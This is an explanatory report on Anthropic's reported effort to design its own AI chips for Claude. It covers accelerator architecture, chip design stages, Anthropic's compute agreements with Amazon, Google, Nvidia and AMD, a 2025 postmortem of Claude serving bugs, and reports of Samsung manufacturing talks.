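# Anthropic's in-house team for designing AI chips for Claude

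## How an AI chip is designed, made and used

On 5 August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude family of AI models, confirmed that it is building an in-house team to design chips for Claude. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the company would design the chips and models together and keep relying on hardware from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*. The company gave no timeline and did not say whether it would manufacture the chips itself, Reuters reported in The Standard's *Anthropic to build in house chip design team for Claude hire engineers*.

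### What an accelerator does

An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models quickly, and most of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A model like Claude represents each token of text (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers and passes it through many layers. Each layer holds grids of numbers, called matrices, that contain the model's parameters. To produce one output number, the chip multiplies each number in the incoming list by the matching parameter in one column of the grid and adds up the products. If the list is (2, 3) and the column is (4, 5), the output is 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. The next column gives the next output number. In large models the lists usually have more than 8,000 numbers, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 guide *How To Scale Your Model*. A grid of 8,000 by 8,000 takes 64 million multiplications, and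 about as many additions, for a single token. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion of these operations a second with 16-bit numbers.

The sums in a grid don't depend on each other, so a chip can work on thousands of them at once. An ordinary processor (CPU) gains little from this, because it reads values from memory and writes the result back for every calculation. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that Nvidia and AMD sell, typically spreads the work over 2,500 to 5,000 small arithmetic units, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*. It is still a general-purpose processor, and each unit has to read its inputs from nearby storage and write its results back there.

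Google's Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, gives up most of that generality. Its multipliers sit in a square grid, called a "systolic array", and each one passes its result to its neighbour. The chip loads the parameters into the grid, the data flow through, and the finished sums come out at the edge without intermediate results being stored in memory. The first TPU, which Google put into its data centres in 2015, had 256 × 256 multipliers. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compared it with an Intel CPU and an Nvidia GPU of the same period on six of Google's own programs. The TPU was on average 15 to 30 times faster, and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. Control circuits took up only 2% of its area, far less than in a CPU or GPU.

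Those ratios are from 2015. Nvidia has since built dedicated matrix units into its GPUs, and the blogger jianyuh (2026), in *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling*, argues that GPUs now resemble TPUs, with cores that specialise in matrix multiplication attached to fast memory. The two still differ in wiring and software. Most TPUs link directly to four or six neighbours, which is cheap and extends to thousands of chips, whereas each H100 in a group of up to 256 can reach any other in one hop, according to How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs*.

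Trainium, the accelerator that Amazon designs and offers through AWS, is closer to the TPU. According to AWS's documentation, its matrix engine is also a systolic array, and software controls what each core keeps in its on-chip memory. The newest version described in AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* has eight of these cores and 144 GiB of memory.

The TPU and Trainium are custom chips, which are accelerators a company designs for its own workloads. Custom chips are also called ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits) or custom silicon. Anthropic can run Claude on the TPU and Trainium, but Google and Amazon decide what goes into them. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Patel and Singh (2026) conclude that custom chips do best where the work is stable and the volume is high, and that GPUs remain the flexible default, with roughly 80% of accelerator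 revenue. Stability is the harder condition for Anthropic to meet because its models change every few months.

### Training, inference and the speed of memory

Training sets a model's parameters by repeatedly adjusting them as enormous amounts of data run through the model. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. A training run takes weeks and nobody is waiting for an individual step, while a user expects an answer within seconds. Inference can also often use less precise numbers. According to figures that Jouppi and colleagues cite, an 8-bit whole-number multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one. Google designed its first TPU for inference alone and bought GPUs for training.

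Inference on a language model has two phases. In "prefill", the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps its multipliers busy, much as training does. In "decode", it produces the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it has to read the parameters from memory again, along with the "key-value cache", a growing store of intermediate results from the conversation so far. It does very little arithmetic with each number it reads. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a 200-billion-parameter model spread over 32 fourth-generation TPUs, where reading the parameters takes about 10 milliseconds per token, however fast the multipliers are. Users served together can share each read of the parameters, but every conversation has its own cache.

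This is why designers care about memory speed as much as arithmetic speed. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2022 the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth (the amount of data that memory can deliver per second) rose 17-fold. Moving data also uses much more energy than arithmetic. Patel and Singh put one 64-bit read from off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. These figures come from an older manufacturing process, but Patel and Singh say the gap has not closed in step with better logic. The industry's main remedy is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor.

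In January 2026 Ma and Patterson, both at Google, could still write that nobody had designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference. In April Google announced separate chips for the two jobs, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Either can do the other's work, as Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, points out, but the specifications that appear in heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) differ in the direction one would expect:

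| | TPU 8t (training) | TPU 8i (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic, 4-bit numbers (thousand trillion operations per second) | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 6.5 TB per second | 8.6 TB per second |
| Fast memory on the chip itself | 128 MB | 384 MB |

### From architecture to production

An AI chip usually goes through architecture, logic design, verification and physical design before tapeout, then manufacture, packaging and testing before production. The milestones in Anthropic's job listing *Technical Program Manager, Silicon* follow the same order. Google took its first TPU through all these stages in 15 months. Jouppi and colleagues describe a rushed project in which the team left out features and made the chip a plug-in card for existing servers to reduce the risk of delay. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom spent nine months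 designing Jalapeño, the inference chip that OpenAI unveiled in June 2026, and used AI to automate some of the manual work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026). The nine months cover only design, and neither project's figure shows how long physical design, manufacture, packaging or testing took.

The first step is architecture, when engineers decide how many multipliers the chip will have, which number formats it will handle, how much memory it needs and how it will connect to other chips. They are designing for models that do not exist yet. Vahdat writes that Google anticipated the demand for inference behind its 2026 chips several years earlier. A mistake at this stage can pass every later check, because a chip can meet its specification and still be poorly suited to the models it has to run. On the first TPU, four of the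 six programs were slowed by waiting for memory, and Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the TPU would have achieved three times the speed with the memory of the GPU they tested. The start-ups Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid external memory by filling their chips with fast on-chip memory, but Ma and Patterson recount that language models soon outgrew it and both companies had to add external memory.

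The engineers then write the logic as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which resembles a computer program and describes which values the chip stores and what happens to them at each tick of its clock. Errors can enter at this stage because an engineer makes a mistake, the specification is wrong, or someone changes it partway through. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, which covers an earlier round of an industry survey, attributes most faults in chip logic to these causes and fewer to blocks of circuitry that the team bought or reused.

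Verification means checking, before anyone makes the chip, that the design does what its specification requires. Engineers have three main ways to do it. They can simulate the RTL on a computer and compare its outputs with the right answers, which lets them inspect every signal but is slow and covers only the cases they thought to try. They can use formal verification to prove mathematically that a property holds for every possible input (for instance, that two units never write to the same place in memory at once), though such proofs are practical mostly for limited parts of a design. They can also load the design onto a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that can be reconfigured to mimic another, and run real software on it. Verification takes roughly half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people in the industry,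 and most projects run late.

Physical design turns the logic into a chip layout. Software places the circuits and routes the wires between them, and engineers check that signals arrive in time, that every part gets enough power and that heat can escape. If a block is too slow, too large or too hot, the team may have to revise the RTL or even the architecture. One sample project in Anthropic's (2026) listing for chip engineers is to run quick layout trials on a critical block and give the results to the architects. The team also has to add circuits for testing, since nobody can probe the inside of a finished chip directly.

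At tapeout, the team sends the finished design to a foundry, a company such as TSMC or Samsung that manufactures chips designed by other companies. The foundry uses the design to make masks, the patterned plates for printing each layer of circuitry onto a silicon wafer. The team can fix mistakes by editing files until then, but later fixes usually require a "respin", with new masks and another wait for the factory. Industry sources told Reuters that designing an advanced AI chip costs roughly half a billion dollars, and a respin adds to that.

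Unavoidable specks and flaws in manufacturing reduce the yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A large chip is more likely to contain a flaw than a small one. Packaging then joins the processor and its memory stacks into one unit, and a bad connection can waste both a good processor and good memory. A stack of the latest high-bandwidth memory can have 16 layers, and Ma and Patterson attribute the memory's rising price partly to the difficulty of making and packaging taller stacks.

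When the first samples arrive, engineers power them up, run test programs and look for faults that simulation missed, which they nearly always find. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents on chip projects reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first version was good enough to produce, down from 14.4% in 2024. Harry Foster of Siemens EDA put the long-run figure at about 30% in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. These figures call for some caution because Siemens sells verification software. It also changed how it recruits respondents in 2024, so earlier results are not strictly comparable, as Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* acknowledges. And a respin, or revised version of the chip, can be anything from a small repair to a major redesign. Even so, a newcomer has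 little reason to plan on a single attempt. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Foster writes that the decline is especially marked among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, the group Anthropic is joining.

SemiWiki ranks analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield as the next causes after faulty logic, and the 2026 respondents also reported firmware and security problems. Once the team has fixed the problems it finds, the foundry and the packaging firm increase output, and testers reject the bad units. Some chips will still fail in service. Google's engineers assume this, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), so the TPU 8t tests itself when idle, and the network can replace a failed chip with a spare.

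### Who does the work

Very few companies do all of this themselves. The chip's owner decides what the chip is for and pays for it. A design partner, such as Broadcom for OpenAI, turns the owner's design into something a foundry can make, and may do much of the physical design. Other firms license out ready-made circuit blocks, called IP (for "intellectual property"). A typical example is the interface between a processor and its memory, which is hard to get right and varies little from chip to chip. The foundry makes the wafers. Other firms may do the packaging and testing, although some foundries also do advanced packaging.

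Anthropic expects to work this way. In a job listing, it describes its chip effort as a "partner-heavy program by design", with outside firms for design services, IP, manufacture, packaging and testing, and says it has "decided to take design authority" over the hardware. Design authority is the right and duty to make the final technical decisions about a chip, whoever carries out the work. The owner writes the specifications, reviews what the partners deliver, and decides what to give up when a feature will not fit. A company can do this without a factory. Google sets the design of its TPUs, and TSMC apparently makes at least the computing parts of the eighth generation, heise online reports. But an owner without a factory has to design within the foundry's manufacturing rules and wait for a place in its schedule. Anthropic may not want design authority over every part of the chip either,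 since its listing for chip engineers includes deciding where to take it and where to rely on partners.

### Compilers and kernels

An accelerator is of little use without software that uses its hardware efficiently. Developers write models in general frameworks such as PyTorch or JAX, and a compiler translates them into the chip's instructions. For the most important operations, engineers write kernels, small programs that each carry out one step, such as a matrix multiplication, in the way that best suits the hardware.

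Specialised chips need more of this work than general ones, because their designers save circuitry by leaving decisions to software. A CPU's cache automatically keeps recently used data close at hand. Each Trainium3 core has 32 MB of local memory that the compiler has to manage explicitly, according to *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* in Tom's Hardware. If the compiler fetches data too late, the multipliers stand idle. The compiler can also affect the chip's design. Google chose the size of the first TPU's main on-chip memory partly to simplify the compiler, because the development schedule was short.

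The shape of the hardware matters too. Google enlarged the multiplier grid from 128 × 128 to 256 × 256 with the sixth-generation TPU, so a matrix has to be twice as large in each direction to fill it. TPU kernel writers therefore need to know the limits of each generation they write for, which is why JAX's *TPU Hardware Reference* lists them by version. Good kernels can reach most of a chip's theoretical speed. In a talk that covered serving Claude on Trainium, a speaker showed tuned kernels that kept the Trainium3 matrix engine 90% busy, according to an automatically generated write-up on DEV Community.

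Amazon supplies the compiler and basic tools for Trainium, and Google supplies them for the TPU. Anthropic would have to provide these for its own chip or pay a partner to do so. Its programme manager's duties include bringing the compiler and kernel teams into design decisions while the hardware can still change.

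## 2023 to May 2026: Claude comes to run on other companies' chips

Anthropic has always trained and run Claude on chips that other companies design, and several of those companies have also invested in it. Google invested first, and had already put $300 million into Anthropic when Amazon announced a larger investment in September 2023, as Confino reported in *What is Anthropic?* (2023). Anthropic has trained and run its models on Google's cloud since 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic signs deal with Google Cloud to expand TPU chip capacity*.

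### Amazon, Trainium and Project Rainier

On 25 September 2023 Amazon said it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic for a minority stake, and Anthropic made AWS its main cloud provider for critical work. According to Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon*, the company also agreed to use Trainium and Inferentia, an older Amazon accelerator for inference, in addition to its existing hardware. The two companies would work together on future versions of both chips.

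Amazon committed another $4 billion in November 2024, bringing its total to $8 billion, and AWS also became Anthropic's main training partner. At the end of that year Amazon announced Project Rainier, a cluster of Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. A cluster is a large group of machines with fast links between them that let them work together on one job, such as training a model. Semafor reported in March 2025 that a single Trainium2 was less powerful than Nvidia's latest chip. Amazon was betting that it could compete by planning entire data centres around its own chip, down to the screws.

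In October 2025 Amazon said the cluster was fully operational, with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips and more than five times the computing power Anthropic had used to train its previous models. The chips filled seven buildings, and AWS reportedly planned 23 more, which would raise the site's power draw above 2.2 gigawatts (SiliconANGLE, 2025). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

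Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, said at an AWS conference in December 2025 that Anthropic was using one million Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic put the number at over one million in April 2026. Diamant attributed the whole million to Project Rainier. Amazon has announced about half that number for the cluster, so the larger figure probably includes Trainium2 chips that Anthropic uses elsewhere.

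Jonathan Gray, who leads Anthropic's work on Trainium inference, told the same audience that Trainium2 served most of Claude's traffic, including the apps, the coding tool Claude Code and the interface for developers. The automatic transcript that Kazuya posted in *AWS re:Invent 2025* has some obvious mishearings, but the passage on traffic is clear.

### Writing kernels and advising Amazon's designers

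Unlike most cloud customers, who use the software that comes with an accelerator, Anthropic wrote much of its own. In November 2024 it announced that its engineers were writing low-level kernels for Trainium and contributing to Neuron, AWS's software for the chip. According to SemiAnalysis, by the time Trainium3 came out a year later, all of Anthropic's Trainium kernels were custom, and so was its inference engine, the program that schedules users' requests and runs the model.

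Gray explained part of this work in his talk. Each Trainium core contains several engines that run in parallel. The tensor engine multiplies small blocks of matrices. The vector engine handles operations over a stream of numbers, such as adding them up, and the scalar engine applies a function to each number separately. Another engine runs ordinary C code for anything that doesn't suit the others. Separate circuits move data between the chip's high-bandwidth memory and a small, fast memory next to the engines. Gray advised kernel writers to keep the tensor engine multiplying all the time. The other engines and the data transfers exist to have the next block ready when the tensor engine finishes the previous one.

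His example was a kernel for attention, the operation a model uses to work out how much each token in a text matters to the others. The kernel does a large matrix multiplication to prepare the inputs, then the attention calculation, then another large multiplication to pass the result on to the rest of the model.

Anthropic's engineers first changed the opening multiplication from 16-bit to 8-bit floating point, which halved the time it took because Trainium2 handles the smaller format twice as fast. Diamant explained earlier in the session that a careless conversion can destroy a model, because the largest values overflow and the smallest become zero in the much narrower 8-bit range. Engineers therefore scale the numbers before converting them. If they use one scale for a whole matrix, a single huge value can push all the others towards zero, so they divide the matrix into small groups and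 scale each group separately.

The attention calculation was harder to speed up. Gray's team used a profiler, a tool that records what each engine is doing down to the nanosecond, and found periods when the tensor engine was idle. The vector engine was moving results from one memory bank to another in many small operations, and starting each one took time. The engineers rearranged the work into fewer, larger moves, which made attention 13% faster. Gray said this may not sound like much, but at Anthropic's scale it saved a huge number of chips.

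A kernel writer can only use the instructions a chip already has, but the chip's designers can add new ones, as another of Diamant's examples shows. Between two matrix multiplications, attention has a step called softmax, which turns a list of scores into weights that add up to one. The 8-bit format made the multiplications much faster, but softmax still needed higher precision, so the tensor engine would have had to wait for it. Amazon's designers anticipated this and gave Trainium3 a new instruction that performs softmax four times as fast with no loss of accuracy. According to the summary that accompanies the transcript, the tensor engine's utilisation in Anthropic's kernels was 60% on Trainium2, compared with the 90% already mentioned for Trainium3.

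Anthropic could influence such decisions through advice. Its engineers have worked with Annapurna Labs, the Israeli chip start-up that Amazon bought in 2015 and that now designs Trainium. In April 2026 Amazon said the two engineering teams were in almost daily contact, on subjects from low-level optimisation to the architecture of future chips. It also said that feedback from training Claude was shaping the next designs, which would benefit its other customers. Both companies gain from presenting the relationship as close, and neither named a feature in these announcements that Anthropic had asked for. Amazon still had authority over the design, but by the spring of 2026 Anthropic had two and a half years' experience of working with a chip's designers.

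### Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD

On 23 October 2025 Anthropic announced a much larger agreement with Google. It planned to use up to one million TPUs, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and expected to have well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025). If the million chips and the gigawatt refer to the same machines, each TPU uses about a kilowatt, including its share of the cooling and networking. Google Cloud (2025) called it Anthropic's largest expansion of TPU use so far and said that the chips would both train and serve Claude. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, attributed the decision to the price-performance that Anthropic's teams had seen from TPUs over several years. Kurian had an interest in promoting the chips, but Anthropic did have long experience with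 them by then.

Anthropic also ran Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, and in November 2025 it secured more of them through Microsoft. It committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and to contract for up to a gigawatt of capacity on Nvidia's systems. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Nvidia and Anthropic also agreed to tune Claude for Nvidia's chips and to consider Anthropic's workloads when designing future Nvidia chips. Anthropic had a similar arrangement with Amazon.

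AMD became a publicly confirmed supplier later, on 22 July 2026. Anthropic agreed to deploy up to two gigawatts of AMD's MI450 GPUs, starting with one gigawatt in the first half of 2027, and AMD committed to invest up to $5 billion, according to AMD (2026). The companies also planned to use Claude to improve ROCm, AMD's software for programming its GPUs. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude was already running on an older AMD chip, the MI355X, though neither company had officially confirmed this before.

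When Anthropic (2026) announced a later TPU agreement, it said that using so many kinds of chip lets it match each job to the hardware that suits it best and leaves customers who depend on Claude less exposed if one platform has trouble. A company that can use several suppliers' chips can also buy more chips when every supplier is short of them.

### What three platforms cost in software

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic found three separate faults, which it described in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). At the time, it served Claude on Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs. Each platform needs its own optimisations, but Anthropic aims to give users answers of the same quality on all of them, so its engineers have to check any infrastructure change on every platform and in every configuration.

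One of the faults had little to do with chips. From 5 August, Anthropic's system mistakenly sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing sent many more requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first message went to a wrong server was likely to have the next ones go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one misrouted message.

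The other two faults occurred on TPUs. One began on 25 August, when Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on the servers. This caused Claude to occasionally give a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. Some users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

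The last fault was in XLA, the TPU's compiler. It took longer to understand, partly because Anthropic's engineers had unknowingly masked it for months.

It arose in the step where Claude chooses its next token. The model calculates a probability for every possible token, then picks one at random, weighted by probability. To avoid nonsense, the software first discards the unlikely tokens. It ranks all the tokens by probability and keeps the top ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%. This ranking is complicated on a TPU system because the model is spread over dozens of chips, each holding only some of the probabilities.

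In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at "temperature zero", a setting that removes randomness and should always produce that token. Its engineers added a workaround.

The cause was a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude's software calculated the probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the part of the TPU that processes lists of numbers works natively in 32 bits, so XLA by default converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4000, the first is higher in 32 bits. In the 16-bit format, neighbouring values in this range are about 0.002 apart, so both numbers round to 0.4004 and become equal. Two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could therefore disagree, and sometimes that token dropped out of the ranking.

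In August 2025 the engineers traced the problem to this mismatch and rewrote the code for choosing tokens. They believed this fixed the cause, so they also removed the December workaround. The new version went live on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates).

The workaround had been hiding a second, more serious error. To save time, Anthropic found the most probable tokens with an operation called "approximate top-k", which is slightly inaccurate by design about the least likely tokens on its list. Those inaccuracies hardly matter. But for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together, the version that XLA produced for the TPU sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. The same code gave correct answers on an ordinary processor.

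The error was also hard to reproduce. Whether it appeared could depend on which operations ran before or after it and whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic confirmed that the error had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believed it had also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It restored the old code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers never reproduced the error there.

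To fix the problem permanently, Anthropic replaced the approximate operation with an exact one and moved more of the calculation to 32 bits. The exact operation had once been too slow, but the engineers found during the investigation that it no longer was, and they accepted a small loss of efficiency. They also worked with the XLA team to fix the compiler.

Anthropic's regular tests had missed the decline users noticed, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. The company promised more sensitive tests and began running them continuously on the systems that serve the public.

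Outside engineers drew different lessons from the bugs. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether the flexibility of using three platforms was worth slower development and a worse customer experience, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The programmer Mike Hearn was more struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code.

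Hearn's objection is partly right. A company that used only TPUs could have run into the same compiler error, and the routing fault could have happened on any hardware. But running Claude on several platforms made the faults harder to diagnose, and it multiplies the checking that every later change needs. Anthropic's own chip would add another platform, but Anthropic's engineers could at least correct that chip's compiler themselves or have a partner do it. In 2025 they had to take the problem to the XLA team.

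### Early 2026: demand outruns capacity

Anthropic's business then grew faster than its supply of chips. Its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion by early April 2026. The number of business customers spending more than $1 million a year doubled to 1,000 in less than two months. When it announced its April agreement with Amazon, the company said such fast growth was straining its infrastructure. Rising consumer use in particular had affected reliability and performance, especially at peak hours.

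Some complaints that spring were unrelated to capacity. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that problems with Claude Code had specific technical causes, which it had since fixed. It added in the same statement that more capacity would arrive in the coming months and that its priority was to get that capacity to users quickly.

Anthropic signed two very large agreements within two weeks. The first, on 6 April, was with Google and Broadcom, which helps Google develop the TPU. Anthropic called it its largest computing commitment to date, but gave its size only as "multiple gigawatts" from 2027. Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts through Broadcom, according to a Broadcom securities filing cited in *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic* (Pattanaik, 2026).

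Anthropic would get some of the new capacity through Google Cloud and the rest as TPUs supplied by Broadcom (Google Cloud, 2026). The agreement therefore brought Anthropic into closer dealings with Broadcom, which was OpenAI's design partner.

The second agreement, on 20 April, was with Amazon. Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to AWS over ten years and secured up to five gigawatts of capacity for training and running Claude. Nearly one gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 was due by the end of 2026. Amazon invested a further $5 billion immediately and offered up to $20 billion more, depending on commercial milestones.

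Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described this as a commitment to run Claude on Trainium for the next decade. The companies' published terms are somewhat looser. The $100 billion also pays for Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, and the accelerator commitment covers Trainium2 through Trainium4, with an option to buy later generations. Anthropic thus kept some freedom over which accelerators it would use in the 2030s. Even so, the trade publication Converge Digest (2026) noted that Anthropic's infrastructure commitments were becoming concentrated with one main partner, while customers could get Claude through all three of the largest clouds.

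The main agreements, including AMD's from July, are as follows:

| Date | Supplier | Chips | Announced or reported capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Google | TPUs, up to one million | Well over 1 GW in 2026 |
| November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia | Nvidia GPUs | Up to 1 GW |
| 6 April 2026 | Google and Broadcom | TPUs | About 3.5 GW through Broadcom, from 2027 |
| 20 April 2026 | Amazon | Trainium2 to Trainium4 | Up to 5 GW, with nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 |
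| 22 July 2026 | AMD | MI450 GPUs | Up to 2 GW, from the first half of 2027 |

The figures in the table add up to more than 12 gigawatts, but Anthropic could use only part of that in the spring of 2026. Several of the figures are upper limits, and most of the capacity would arrive in 2027 or later. The Google agreement of October 2025 and the Amazon agreement were together supposed to provide roughly two gigawatts during 2026, and Anthropic's revenue had already more than tripled that year by April.

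This helps to explain why Anthropic also rented Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from SpaceX. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built the data centre and filled it with Nvidia GPUs, and SpaceX gained it by acquiring xAI. Renting it meant paying a direct competitor, since xAI develops the Grok models. But the building and its chips already existed, while much of the capacity in the April agreements had yet to be built.

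### The first report of an Anthropic chip

On 9 April 2026, three days after the agreement with Google and Broadcom, Reuters reported in *Anthropic weighs building its own AI chips, sources say* (2026) that Anthropic was considering designing its own chips. Two people with knowledge of the matter and a third who had been briefed on Anthropic's plans described the idea as a response to the shortage of AI chips. Reuters compared the discussions to efforts already under way at Meta and OpenAI to design their own chips.

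A new chip would have come too late to ease the shortage Anthropic faced that spring. If supply was the motive, Anthropic must have been thinking about the years after 2026, when it would already have several gigawatts of TPUs and Trainium chips on order.

The plans were at an early stage, and the sources said Anthropic might still decide only to buy chips. One said the company had not committed to a particular design or put together a dedicated team. An Anthropic spokesperson declined to comment.

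## July 2026: talks with Samsung, and the supplies any new chip needs

On 2 July 2026 The Information reported that Anthropic had begun early work on its own AI chip and had talked to Samsung Electronics about manufacturing it. The article, Qianer Liu's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, cited three people with direct knowledge of the project. Some later articles, including one by SiliconANGLE, dated the story to June.

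Anthropic had not decided what the chip would do, how powerful it would be or how it would fit into a server, and it could still abandon the project, according to *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026). The South Korean news agency Yonhap reported that Anthropic was considering Samsung's 2-nanometre process and its advanced packaging. "2-nanometre" is the industry's name for the newest generation of manufacturing, which fits more transistors onto a chip, and no longer refers to the size of any particular part. Anthropic was also talking to several chip design companies but had not started detailed design, according to *Anthropic Reportedly Eyes Custom AI Chip* (TrendForce, 2026), which summarised the Korean coverage.

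Samsung had no design to manufacture yet, but the talks may still have been serious, because a customer and a foundry can discuss prices and reserve capacity long before tapeout.

Anthropic confirmed none of this. It told TechCrunch that hardware from Google, Amazon and Nvidia would remain central to its plans and that it had nothing to add about Samsung. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly explores custom chip manufacturing with Samsung* says the company also declined to comment on any chip plans of its own.

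### The reported order

Korean newspapers had linked Anthropic and Samsung before The Information did. When Anthropic announced its Series H funding round in May, it named Samsung, SK hynix and Micron as "strategic infrastructure partners" that supply memory, storage and logic chips. Logic chips are processors, and Samsung is the only one of the three with a foundry, so The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Foundry Likely to Win Anthropic "Claude AI Chip" Orders* concluded that it would probably make Anthropic's chips. Saleem, in *Anthropic's Offhand Mention Of 'Logic Chips' Has The Korean Media Salivating*, thought a passing phrase was far too little evidence for this, and noted that the chip company MediaTek had just quashed a very similar rumour.

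On 14 July the Korean publication NewsWorks reported that Samsung had won the order. As Zafar (2026) recounts in *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer*, some of its unnamed industry sources said Samsung was likely to win orders because it was the only partner with a foundry, the same argument made in May. An insider made a new claim, that Samsung's foundry division had already decided to produce Anthropic's chips.

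Other outlets repeated the story with more confidence. SamMobile (2026) described a major contract that included packaging, but its source was also NewsWorks. These articles therefore add little evidence beyond the insider's claim. They appeared less than two weeks after Yonhap reported that detailed design had not begun.

It was still unclear in August whether Samsung could win Anthropic as a 2-nanometre customer. 조 (2026) raised the question in *앤스로픽도 AI칩 직접 만든다…삼성전자 2나노 수주 '촉각'* the day after Anthropic confirmed its chip team.

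Much more specific claims appeared in October. Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node* reported that Anthropic would start with about 200,000 chips on SF2, Samsung's first 2-nanometre process, and that Broadcom would handle design and implementation. Each chip would do about 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, draw up to 1,300 watts, and have 192 or 288 GB of HBM3E, a type of high-bandwidth memory. HardverFokusz.hu's *Samsung 2nm-es chippel erősít az Anthropic* (2026) gave the same figures and added that Samsung would make the chips in South Korea. Because the figures match so closely, both articles probably draw on the same report.

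Even then, Design & Reuse wrote only that Samsung "may be on the verge" of a deal, three months after NewsWorks had reported the deal as done. Neither company had announced an order by early December. The October figures are plausible for an inference chip (Google's TPU 8i also has 288 GB of memory), but HBM3E is a generation behind the HBM4 that Samsung began shipping in February 2026. Anthropic might accept older memory because it is easier to get, but it would be an odd choice for a chip that could hardly reach data centres before late 2027.

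### Why Samsung is a candidate

Samsung is a distant second in contract chip manufacturing. In the third quarter of 2026 it had 6.4% of the market and TSMC had 75%, according to Counterpoint Research. Samsung's share fell from 6.9% in the previous quarter because its revenue grew by 6% while TSMC's grew by 16%.

Samsung is a smaller foundry than TSMC, but it may be able to offer 2-nanometre capacity sooner and at a lower price. Analysts cited in *三星晶圆代工拿下Anthropic自研AI芯片制造订单，采用2nm工艺* (钟, 2026) believed that customers had booked TSMC's 2-nanometre lines until 2028 or 2029, while Samsung's new factory in Taylor, Texas, could start mass production in 2027. Samsung has also reportedly cut its price for a 2-nanometre wafer to around $20,000, about a third below TSMC's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*.

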